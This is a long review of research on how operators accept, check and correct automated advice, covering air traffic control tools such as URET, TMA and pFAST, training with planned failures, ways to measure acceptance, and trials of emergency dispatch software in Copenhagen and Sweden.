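The students in the 2024 experiment used the fuller display mainly to accept good advice. They did not get better at rejecting bad advice, even though the display contained the evidence they needed. For example, when the software failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Students could notice this only by comparing the graph with the map, and such a graph appeals to people largely because it seems to make that comparison unnecessary.

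The fuller display was still worth having in that experiment, because students accepted more good advice without accepting significantly more bad advice. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling it from right advice.

Even trained professionals can miss a model's errors when they are shown the basis for its predictions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with images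 highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind them, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than with no help, and the difference the images made was not statistically significant. The images often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, but most clinicians did not take that as a warning.

Showing users how confident the system is has had mixed results. In the 2024 experiment, some students saw whether the software was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When it was somewhat confident, they rejected more of both the bad and the good advice, and gained nothing overall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had better results with pilots flying in icing conditions, whose aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. A pilot who always rejected low-confidence advice would have been right to do so three times out of four. When advice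 is right 60% of the time, rejecting all of it would be a mistake, so the user has to check each case, and a confidence label does not make the checking easier.

Designers can also make people think before they see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried several ways of doing this, such as asking for a decision before showing the software's advice. These designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a developer who chose by user ratings alone would have picked a design that led people to accept more wrong advice.

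The opposite can happen when users already have a firm view of the right answer. In MAHALO, for example, a fuller display made controllers agree less with some of the advice.

### Two transparent traffic-control agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), air traffic controllers watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, each direct simulated traffic, and judged them from their displayed reasoning. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. Falcon works out efficient routes for several aircraft together. For any aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that had affected the program's decision and listed recent instructions. With Falcon, it also showed the planned routes. The controllers said what they thought as they watched.

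The highlighting helped the controllers find particular faults in Hawk. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They could see that Hawk was too cautious about overtaking, which is far more useful to its developers than a low trust score. In another case, they could see that Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, but they could not understand why.

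Falcon showed more and was harder to follow. One controller said its display of every flight's plan was "a lot to interpret". Any program that plans for many aircraft at once has this problem, because it may turn one aircraft because of the routes of five others. An explanation short enough to use would leave out part of the reason.

Transparency sometimes gave the controllers reasons to distrust a program. One described becoming steadily more negative as a program repeatedly failed to deal with pairs of aircraft early. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may understand a program and accept that it is safe, yet still not trust it if its work falls short of their professional standards. That result is disappointing for a developer hoping to raise acceptance, but good if the aim is for trust to match the quality of the system.

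These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. The controllers could not correct the programs. They also watched without being responsible for the traffic, so they could study the display for longer than someone who has to talk to pilots.

Another approach is to build the program so that the explanation is the actual reason for the decision. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, a program that chooses from a list of tactics supplied by expert controllers. It links every instruction to a tactic and to the condition that triggered it. A controller who disagrees can therefore identify the step to question. Controllers have only taken part in preliminary walkthroughs, so it is not yet known whether they would use these links during live traffic.

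### Ways to correct the system

A user who spots a wrong inference needs a way to respond. Common methods differ in whether they fix the immediate result or its cause.

| Method | What it corrects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Stops all further changes | The user loses the useful help too, and may forget to turn it back on |
| Undo | Reverses the latest change | The system still holds the wrong inference and may repeat the change |
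| Approval before a change | Stops a wrong change from happening | The user approves without reading, or is too busy to answer |
| Notice after a change | Tells the user what to check | The user misses the notice, or the change is already irreversible |
| Editing a proposal | Changes the faulty part and keeps the rest | The edit upsets another part of the plan |
| Stating one's intent | Corrects the inference behind later changes | The system has no name for what the user is doing |

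MCAS is an extreme example of what happens when users can undo a change but not correct its cause. The pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but the software was still receiving the faulty sensor reading, so it pushed the nose down again. An adaptive display could create a similar problem on a smaller scale if a pilot closes a threat map but the software still infers that the aircraft is under attack. The map may then reappear immediately. The software should treat the pilot's action as evidence about what the pilot is doing, or at least wait for new evidence before reopening the map.

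Having users state their intent avoids this problem, and Funk and Miller's argument favours this method. It also lets users confirm that the software has registered their choice, as when a pilot selects "reconnaissance" and the attack displays disappear. The method works best with a short list of tasks. However, it adds work for users, and their last statement can go out of date just as the software's guess can.

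Editing a proposal suits users who accept the general idea but want to change a detail. This is simple when the details are independent, such as the size of a gap between two aircraft. It would be difficult with a program like Falcon, because a controller who moves one aircraft may invalidate the plans for several others. The software then has to recalculate quickly and show the consequences.

Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, describe a program that finds a conflict-free route in 3.2 milliseconds on average in one Dutch sector. That is fast enough to let a controller try out one possible route after another and see the results immediately, though Zou and colleagues did not test the program with controllers.

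A display can also leave the solution to the user from the start. In 2024, the Maastricht control centre introduced a tool that helps controllers resolve conflicts by showing which headings and speeds are safe. The controller picks one, so there is no machine decision to override. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that controllers using such displays often do not find the most efficient solution. *Deciphering automation transparency* notes that most experiments have added explanations to a recommendation, and that the recommendation itself may encourage people to go along with the machine. Providing the extra information without the advice may sometimes be better.

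### Does a small adjustment make people accept an algorithm?

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found a simple way to reduce it. They paid people for accurately forecasting students' test results and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. They told people that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

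When people had to take the model's forecasts unchanged, about a third chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, about three quarters chose it. In another experiment, a limit of two points worked about as well as a limit of 10. People seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much. A two-point change is small compared with the model's average error, so allowing it reduces accuracy only slightly and can persuade people to use a better forecast than their own.

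It is less clear that this works with experts. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. The study did not test whether the professionals would have used the algorithm more if they could adjust it. Vogl and colleagues came closer to testing this with their Army aviators. Being able to decline help improved the pilots' understanding but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the software.

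A controller who turns an aircraft five degrees further sees the effect within minutes and is responsible for it, whereas a forecaster who changes a number by two points affects nothing else and learns much later, if ever, whether it helped. Experts will probably value an adjustment for what it lets them do, and a token one could backfire. Controllers who notice that the permitted changes never make any difference have good reason to feel that the designers are managing them.

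### When there is no time to correct

A correction is useful only if the user can make it before the harm occurs. If *n* is the time it takes to notice the system's action, *j* the time to judge it, *a* the time to respond and *T* the time before the result is serious or irreversible, then

*n* + *j* + *a* < *T*.

Auto GCAS could not ask the pilot first, because it acts with 1.5 seconds left, and the air traffic controllers in MUFASA needed five or six seconds to respond to a piece of advice.

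Working with a more independent system takes longer. In *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues tested two displays for a "digital controller", which directs some flights itself and asks a human for help with others. Four controllers and six other air traffic experts looked at a still picture of traffic, dealt with a request from the digital controller, then looked back and tried to spot what had changed. They took about 19 seconds per request with either display, and they missed about a third of the changes.

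In the emergency scenario, people noticed only 44% of the changes with one display and 63% with the other. The test was small and used still pictures, so these figures are rough. They suggest, though, that a controller who is asked to approve a proposal may stop following the other traffic while answering. This lapse would not appear in a log of accepted and rejected proposals.

When there is no time to ask for approval, users can consent in advance, as pilots did with the Pilot's Associate. Vogl and colleagues would also allow forced takeovers in emergencies such as an imminent collision, if the system makes the reason clear and lets the user quickly take back control. Changing a display should rarely require a forced takeover. For example, software that detects a possible attack can show the threat map beside the page the pilot is using, and the pilot can dismiss the map when there is time.

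## Training users and introducing the system

Users can correct a wrong display only if they notice that it is wrong, and that depends partly on what they have learned to look for. Training therefore has to teach them what the system can do, when it fails, and what they still have to check or decide themselves, as well as how to use the controls.

Explaining how the system works can help, as it did when Pharmer and colleagues told people in advance which factors a ship collision-avoidance aid would consider. Trainers can also let people practise while the system works normally. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) describes how American controllers learned to use software that plans the order of arriving aircraft. They began in a simulator and then "shadowed" real traffic, with the software running offline and giving advice on live flights. They compared its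 advice with the instructions they would normally give and worked out the reasons for any differences.

Shadowing shows users where they and the software disagree, at no risk to the traffic. But if the software is reliable, weeks of shadowing may include no serious failure, and users may conclude that they don't need to check the software.

### Practising with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether trainees need to see an aid fail or only to hear that it can. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers taught all the students to find faults by hand, warned them that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of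 the students and missed two faults out of ten for the rest.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked this fault until the system was in a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. The students who had seen misses had also looked up readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute instead of 14.

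The number of faults that go unnoticed is the number the aid misses multiplied by the share of those that users overlook. Cutting that share from 80% to 18% therefore helps as much as making the aid miss 77% fewer faults. This is a rough estimate, since the percentages imply groups of only ten and eleven people. The advantage also disappeared at the next miss, which 22% of the unprepared students and 18% of the prepared ones overlooked. The unprepared students had learned to keep looking after a single miss, which was harmless in a simulator but could kill people in a chemical plant.

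Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students against its wrong diagnoses. When it misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, and the groups barely differed. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned to doubt the function they had seen fail but did not become more careful in general. That is good calibration, but it means trainers need an exercise for each way the system can fail. For an adaptive display, these failures would include inferring the wrong task, leaving out something important, and not changing when the task does.

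A larger experiment with 88 students confirmed that seeing a wrong diagnosis helps people catch the next one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half the students had also seen one at the start. Two of those 44 followed the wrong advice at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen an early failure. Trust fell sharply after the early failure, recovered slowly, and stayed below that of students who had seen only correct advice.

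Of the eleven students who followed the wrong advice, five had looked up all the readings needed to show it was wrong. Four of those five seemed not to have taken the readings in properly. More practice at opening the right readings would not have helped them, but a display that put the contradictory reading beside the diagnosis might have.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from over-relying on imperfect aids. It reports both problems in experts as well as beginners. The experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18% of the better-prepared students still overlooked the first miss. The experiments are a good reason to practise with failures, but they tested students on the same day as the training or the earlier failure,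 so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

Planned failures can also make users distrust the system too much. An aid that misses two faults in ten during training may miss only one in a thousand in use, and Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust is hard to regain after a bad start. Trainers should therefore tell users that failures are much more common in the exercise than in real work, and focus on the conditions that cause failures.

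### What training cannot repair

Training can teach people to check a system only if the display shows the evidence they need and leaves them time to use it. CODA's five-second veto window would be too short even if controllers understood the assistant well. Training also does little to help when using and checking the system takes longer than doing the job by hand.

Evaluators can find it hard to tell whether a problem comes from a system's design or from users' lack of practice. *Lessons Learned from the UH-60M Early User Demonstrations* (Kern, Kennedy and Moore, 2003) describes the development of a digital cockpit for the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. In May 2003, four pilots flew simulated missions in it over three days. Observers saw the pilots' workload and teamwork improve, and concluded that they were still teaching themselves the cockpit during the evaluation. Sending digital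 messages received the worst workload rating, but because the pilots were still learning, it is unclear from that rating whether messaging needed a better design or more practice. Evaluators could find out by training people until their performance levels off, since any remaining difficulty is probably due to the design.

### Involving users in the design

Designers can avoid some of these problems by working with users from the start, but users do not always end up wanting what they first ask for. Miller and Dorneich report that users often dropped their first ideas about how to interact with an associate after even fairly short use of a real one. They also estimate that the interface typically took 5% or less of the development effort, although users experience every fault in the system through it.

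The Black Hawk team dealt with this by letting pilots try ideas in a simulator that engineers could quickly reconfigure. At one meeting, specialists compared five working versions of a page about the helicopter's defences, which had begun as sketches on a restaurant napkin. They combined the best parts of several versions into a page that a questionnaire asking pilots to pick from the original sketches could not have produced.

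Kern and colleagues credit much of the programme's success to a core group of pilots and specialists who took part throughout. This continuity saves time, but people who have worked on a design for two years, unlike a new pilot, know why each page looks as it does, so designers need to test it on users who had no part in making it. The team did bring in ordinary Army pilots for its larger demonstrations, though four pilots are too few to represent a whole service.

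### The Free Flight tools

In the late 1990s, the FAA expected air traffic to outgrow the capacity of American airspace. Its Free Flight Program introduced new software at a limited number of sites between 1998 and 2002. Nextgov's *Change is in the air* (2002) reports that the push came largely from future users, with airlines, controllers, pilots and technicians telling the FAA which tools they wanted and where.

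In *Controller Acceptance of New Air Traffic Control (ATC) Automation*, Meyer compares how controllers received the three tools that advised them. The comparison is an insider's opinion, not a survey. Meyer worked in the programme's office and had more than twenty years' experience in air traffic control.

| Tool | What it told the controller | Where it appeared | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) | Possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and whether a new route would cause one | A separate screen | Well accepted |
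| Traffic Management Advisor (TMA) | How long to delay each arriving aircraft | A list on the radar screen | Mixed |
| Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) | Which runway each aircraft should use, and in what order | Beside the aircraft's symbol on the radar screen | Poor |

URET left the solution to the controller and saved a lot of typing. *Free Flight Tools Show Promise, but Implementation Challenges Remain* (GAO, 2001), a report by auditors for the US Congress, cites users who said that changing a flight plan took three keystrokes with URET and more than 30 without it. Westin cites a study that found controllers rejecting URET in conflict situations, which seems to contradict Meyer. Both may be right, because a controller can value a tool for changing routes and still ignore its advice about conflicts.

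TMA required more of controllers. Many centres kept arriving aircraft a set number of miles apart, whereas TMA gave each aircraft a time to reach a certain point. According to Meyer, centres that already spaced aircraft by time readily accepted the tool, while others resisted it. Meyer advises managers to introduce a new way of working separately from the software, or users will blame the software for the change. Los Angeles Center first trained a team of controllers in a simulator, so they could see the benefits and see that the adjustments were reasonable. The team included some of the approach controllers who would receive the traffic. Early feedback was very positive.

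The FAA made this harder by postponing and changing TMA's planned functions, so controllers did not know what to expect. GAO also found that the agency relied mainly on users to write and present the training, though these users said they lacked the expertise. Controllers also had reason to be cautious because the FAA's earlier attempts at new technology had run into serious trouble.

### Why controllers refused pFAST

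pFAST came from a project that did much of what experts on user involvement recommend. Controllers helped to shape the software from early on, and specialists in human performance spent about 30,000 hours on the wider project between 1992 and 1997. In trials at Dallas, controllers became more confident after using the tool with live traffic and seeing the flow improve by 13%. In 1998 National Research Council judged the project well conceived.

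pFAST did not repeat this success at other sites. Los Angeles, Atlanta and Minneapolis received it between February and June 2001, but work on it had stopped by December. The developers had spent years at Dallas learning local procedures and earning controllers' trust, and neither the software settings nor the trust transferred easily to another airport.

A small group of controllers had helped design pFAST's interface, and some people said the controllers had designed it themselves. Meyer suggests that they put each aircraft's runway beside its symbol so that users would not have to look away at a separate list. The group saw the runway as a suggestion because they understood the software's calculations and goals, but to their colleagues it looked like a decision somebody had already made without giving reasons.

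Meyer also suspects that pFAST threatened a source of pride. Controllers enjoy building a good sequence of arrivals, and might complain about the software's quality instead of admitting that it spoiled the job. This is plausible, but it is not a reason to dismiss their complaints. *Free Flight Phase 1 Technologies* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2001) reports that work on the tool stopped because of serious technical problems, and GAO also cites cost and the difficulty of customising the tool for each site. At Southern California's approach control, pFAST could not assign runways properly without major adjustments.

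The controllers there ignored the runways pFAST assigned, but they had its underlying information about approaching traffic put on separate displays, which helped them make their own decisions. Elsewhere, the FAA continued with URET and TMA but left pFAST out of the programme's next phase.

Meyer concludes that controllers criticise a tool more the more it appears to make decisions for them. The evidence is weak because it covers only three tools, and one of them, pFAST, also had the worst technical problems. The programme's most cost-effective investment was a $64 million system for sharing schedules and forecasts between airlines and the FAA (URET cost $297 million). It fits the pattern, but it was also simpler to build and had different users.

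For software that actually makes decisions, Meyer advises against handing over judgement bit by bit while a person remains in charge. In the 1920s, police officers often operated traffic signals by hand at busy times and let timers run them at quiet ones. Nobody expected an officer to stand at a junction and obey a timer. Maastricht's plan to put a computer fully in charge of simple flights follows similar logic.

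### Stalled automation at Schiphol

Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport aims to fully automate the work around its aircraft by 2050. Most of its projects automate physical work instead of adapting displays, but they show how an organisation can stall a system before users get to judge it. *Why does Automation Adoption in Organizations Remain a Fallacy?* (Gomez-Beldarrain, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people working on five projects, including driverless buses, snow clearing and baggage handling. The staff were optimistic about the technology but expected slow permits for testing and reluctance among the many companies and authorities that share the airfield.

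In a follow-up study, *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of the airport's innovation department. A driverless bus had run on one route for ten months in a row, and the team had fixed the faults it found, but some of the people who had to agree were still not convinced it was safe. The airport had no shared standard of proof, so the team kept collecting evidence without knowing how much would be enough. The team could have asked the sceptics to name a standard before the trial began.

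The department generally proved that a machine worked before deciding who would work with it and what they would do if it failed. One manager defended this order, saying that detailed planning is wasted if the technology is unsuitable. Others thought the operations staff were involved too late, and two said that reorganising the existing work might sometimes be simpler than automating it.

Their plans for failure also varied. The airport had trained 26 employees to use a self-driving wheelchair and reset it after a malfunction, but another member of the department thought a fallback might be needed only if the technology was not proven enough. The training experiments suggest that even proven technology may need a fallback, because the students whose aid had never failed in training were the least prepared when it did.

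### Jobs, blame and compulsory use

A baggage-loading robot met "a lot of backlash" at Schiphol, and the innovation department was trying to change workers' attitudes. But the robot was sometimes slower than people, so some at the airport doubted its usefulness. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues interviewed only innovation staff, so their study doesn't include the workers' own reasons. The staff also expected that workers who supervised machines during trials would be replaced once the trials ended. These workers have good reason to be unenthusiastic, even if the machine works well.

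Staff can be right to fear that new technology will cut jobs. Meyer quotes a General Electric engineer who calculated in 1928 that signals at 3,000 New York junctions cost $1 million, while equivalent policing would have taken 6,000 officers and cost $15 million. Airports today introduce technology both to cut costs and to make up for a shortage of workers, according to ITF (2025), a report for the international federation of transport unions. Staff can't tell from the equipment which purpose it will serve. Managers who intend only to fill vacancies could say so in a written agreement, which is still needed even if training explains the software's benefits.

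Unions do not always resist new systems. In 2002, an official of the American pilots' union ALPA told Nextgov that the union considered Free Flight critical to the well-being of its members' employers. The programme was meant to give pilots more direct routes and did not threaten their jobs.

An organisation must also decide who will answer for mistakes. If managers blame users both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice, users have a strong reason to avoid the system. Telling them to "always check" does not solve this. All of Bahner's students had been warned to check, yet most of those given only the warning failed to notice the first fault the system missed. Such warnings may do more to shift blame to users than to prevent errors. It would be fairer to ask whether the display showed the evidence, and whether the user had the time and training to act on it.

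When a system is voluntary, users can avoid it if it is bad, and managers can reliably measure whether users want it. This works for a tool like URET's route check, which helps each controller separately, but less well when the benefit depends on everyone taking part. For example, if arriving aircraft pass through four sectors and each controller independently chooses to follow the timing plan 80% of the time, all four will follow it for only 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 41% of flights.

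A shared plan of this kind may have to become compulsory, preferably after a voluntary trial at a few sites. Controllers should still be able to depart from the plan when safety requires it. Once use is compulsory, managers can't judge whether controllers accept the system from high usage, because controllers may only be following the rule. Managers have to look at overrides, workarounds and complaints instead.

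## Testing acceptance before the system is used

Once a system is compulsory, managers learn little about acceptance from high usage, so they need to test acceptance while users can still refuse. Problems are also cheaper to fix before the system reaches every site. But developers often test something easier, such as the software's accuracy on recorded data, and assume that acceptance will follow.

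### Five kinds of test

Evaluators should begin with the tests that are cheap and can't hurt anyone. The table gives a sensible order.

| Test | What it can show about acceptance | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Component accuracy: engineers run the software on recorded cases | Whether errors are so common that users would be right to refuse it | Whether users would notice, believe or act on a correct output |
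| Silent running: the software works on live data beside current practice, with its output hidden | How many alerts users would get, how many would be warranted, and whether they would come in time | How users would react |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation: real users work with the system on simulated events | What users do with good and bad advice, including in emergencies | Whether they would do the same with lives at stake and after months of use |
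| Limited trial: a few sites or volunteers use it for real work | Whether people keep using it when they are free to stop | Whether other sites would accept it, or whether it improved results |
| Randomised trial: chance decides who gets it, or for which cases | Whether having the system changes decisions and outcomes | Why users accepted or refused it, and how they handle very rare failures |

During silent running, evaluators can also measure how often the hidden advice matches what users do. If it matches 95% of the time, the software could change at most 5% of decisions. An acceptance rate of 95% after the advice becomes visible might then mean only that users are making the same decisions as before.

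Evaluators can safely give users wrong advice on purpose only in simulation. They usually have to plant these errors, because software that is right 98% of the time gives only about 20 bad pieces of advice in 1,000. Planted errors can teach people to distrust a good system, so it is safer to use many participants and give each of them only a few.

A successful trial at one site may not carry over to others, as the FAA found with pFAST after the Dallas trial. Results from volunteers may not carry over to other users either, because people who sign up to try new software probably like it more than most users do.

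In a randomised trial, evaluators must choose whether to randomise cases or people. If the same person gets help with some cases and not others, the trial needs fewer people. But that person may learn from the help and do better on the cases without it, which would hide part of the benefit. Randomising whole teams reduces this problem but requires a much larger trial.

### Good advice and bad advice

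The common measures of acceptance can give conflicting results. Ratings are quick to collect but can favour the wrong design, as they did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Optional use is better evidence because it is behaviour, though some people leave a system on only because they never get round to turning it off. Joint performance, the results that the user and the system achieve together, is closest to what patients and passengers care about, but a good average can hide a few disastrous decisions to follow wrong advice.

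The share of advice that users accept is easy to get from a log but can mislead. Suppose two groups of controllers each receive 80 good and 20 bad pieces of advice, and each group accepts 80 of the 100.

| | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Group B | 78 | 2 | 80 |

Suppose 80 pieces of advice are good and 20 are bad. Group A accepts 80% of the good advice and 80% of the bad, so its choices don't depend on the quality of the advice. Group B accepts 97.5% of the good advice and 10% of the bad. If refusing good advice always leads to a mistake and refusing bad advice always avoids one, Group A makes 64 + 4 = 68 right decisions and Group B makes 78 + 18 = 96. Group A would have made 80 right decisions by accepting everything. The assumption underrates users who refuse good advice, since they often have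 another good solution, as MUFASA's controllers did.

Let *q* be the share of advice that is good, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of good and bad advice that users accept. Then

overall acceptance = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

A developer can raise this figure by persuading users to accept more bad advice, so the difference *a* − *b* is a better target. It is zero for Group A and 87.5 percentage points for Group B. Evaluators should still report *a* and *b* separately, because accepting a piece of bad advice may do far more harm than refusing a piece of good advice.

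Users who judged every piece of advice correctly would accept exactly the share that is good, which is 80% in the example. If 95 of the 100 pieces were good, users who accepted 80 would be refusing at least 15 good ones, so no acceptance rate is good or bad by itself. To calculate *a* and *b*, evaluators must judge the advice independently of what the user chose, for example by using the later outcome or a panel of experts who have not seen the user's decision.

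### Comparisons and pass marks

New systems often come with better sensors, larger screens and faster computers, and users may like these more than the adaptation. Suppose operators take 60 seconds to find a fault with the old equipment and 43 seconds with a new adaptive display. If the new equipment with a fixed display takes 45 seconds, the adaptation saves only two of the 17 seconds. Evaluators can find this out only by testing the new equipment with the adaptation switched off, and neither the helicopter simulation nor CODA's isolated the adaptation this way. If users could also set the display themselves, comparing their settings with the software's would show which work better.

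Evaluators should set the pass marks before they see any results. If a system has no effect and evaluators check ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40% chance that at least one will look significant. For an advisory tool, they might require users to accept at least 90% of good advice and no more than 20% of bad advice, and to make better decisions than users with a fixed display. They should also agree on a result that would stop the project. Without agreed standards, a trial can drag on, as the trial of Schiphol's driverless bus did.

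### What a small sample allows

Simulators and expert users are expensive, so many tests involve fewer than ten people. Suppose eight users are free to switch a system off and all eight keep it on. The natural estimate is that everyone would, but if only 63% of all such users would keep it on, eight independent users would still all do so about one time in 40 (0.63<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.025). The usual 95% confidence interval for the true share therefore runs from about 63% to 100%. When all *n* users agree, the lower limit is

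0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

To raise it to 90%, evaluators would need 36 users who all kept the system on.

The formula also assumes that users decide independently. All eight pilots in the helicopter simulation left the display functions on, but they flew in crews of two. If each crew made one joint decision, there were only four decisions, and the lower limit falls to about 40%.

Evaluators need even larger numbers to compare two groups. They need about 200 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 90%. Several decisions by one person provide less evidence than the same number by different people. A small simulation can still reveal serious faults, but it provides much weaker evidence that a system has none. If three out of eight users misread a warning, for example, the designers have good reason to change it.

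### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Accurate software did not clearly help dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency call centre. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description and talk the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to calls and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second.

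The software had detected cardiac arrests well on recorded calls and did equally well on live ones. The 169,049 live calls included 1,110 cardiac arrests, of which the software detected 85.0% and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Each time the software suspected an arrest, the trial randomly assigned the alert to be shown to the dispatcher or only recorded, which was a form of silent running.

Among confirmed arrests that the software had detected, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw the alert were no faster and did not start instructions for chest compressions significantly more often.

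These results do not rule out a modest benefit. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, roughly the gap between the software and dispatchers in earlier work. But they included only arrests that the software detected, which selected calls that dispatchers also found fairly easy. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points.

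Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not following the alerts, and regret not training them more. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest despite a correct alert on the screen. However, only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct. It raised 4,283 false alerts, whether shown to dispatchers or hidden, or about 79 for each of the 54 arrests that it detected and dispatchers missed.

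*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software gave no reasons for its alerts, so dispatchers also could not easily tell which ones to believe. Following every alert would have meant 1,519 more emergency dispatches, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A service with spare ambulances might accept that, but elsewhere the extra dispatches might leave another patient waiting. The dispatchers' caution was therefore at least partly reasonable, and better training alone would not have removed the reason for it.

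Speech recognition has improved greatly since the trial ended in 2019, and a model built in 2026 could well raise fewer false alerts. Its developers would still have to test whether dispatchers act on the true ones.

### A later trial in Sweden

Few researchers have run such tests. Lee, Kim and Chang's review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026), found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. Eleven of the others developed a model and tested it on past data from the same source.

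The other trial took place at two Swedish dispatch centres. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when one ambulance became free while several patients with less urgent needs were waiting. Software marked the patient it scored as most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was not. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient to send the ambulance to. Spangler and colleagues counted the choice as correct if the chosen patient later had the worst, or equal worst, vital signs.

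Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it, while random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and the trial ended with 1,245 comparisons instead of the planned 1,500. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the random procedure used to fill in missing data could change whether the result is significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high. The trial is encouraging but not strong evidence that dispatchers can benefit from such advice.

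In the trial, dispatchers who saw the software's advice on where to send the ambulance chose the same patient as the software 80.9% of the time. Dispatchers who did not see the advice did so 54.0% of the time, so the advice seems to have changed only about 27 decisions in 100.

Dispatchers also behaved rather like Group A in the earlier example, hardly using the colours that warned them when the software's confidence was low. They followed the software 81.7% of the time when its confidence was high and 80.3% when it was not, although its choice was correct in 78.5% of the high-confidence cases and only 67.4% of the others.

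Spangler and colleagues estimate that if the dispatch nurses had always followed the software, 72.2% of choices would have been correct, 3.9 percentage points more than the actual figure. The nurses overrode the software 19.1% of the time, so in those cases its choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs (3.9 / 19.1 ≈ 0.20). Some of these overrides may still have been sound, because vital signs do not capture everything that makes a patient's need urgent, and the nurses had spoken to the callers.

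The trial's records also contain an unplanned measure of acceptance. Dispatchers sometimes abandoned a comparison and ran it again before sending an ambulance. Of the 350 abandoned comparisons, 200 had shown no advice, which is more than chance would predict. Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers were trying again in the hope of seeing advice. Such repeats are a flaw in a randomised trial, but dispatchers who made them for this reason presumably wanted the advice.

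### Examining software like a trainee

Outcome measures can miss faults that an experienced professional would notice at once. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) therefore examined two programs, Hawk and Falcon, on a version of the course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, gives to new trainees. Controllers had already judged the programs' reasoning in the study by Procter and colleagues.

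Trainees spend five months on the course, which must cover what British regulations require, and direct simulated traffic in about 30 practice exercises. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator. They let developers use the practice exercises freely but hid the examination exercises from them. Each program took three half-hour examinations. Instructors graded its safety, planning, control of aircraft and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and explained their grades in writing. A separate assessor then decided whether each skill was satisfactory overall.

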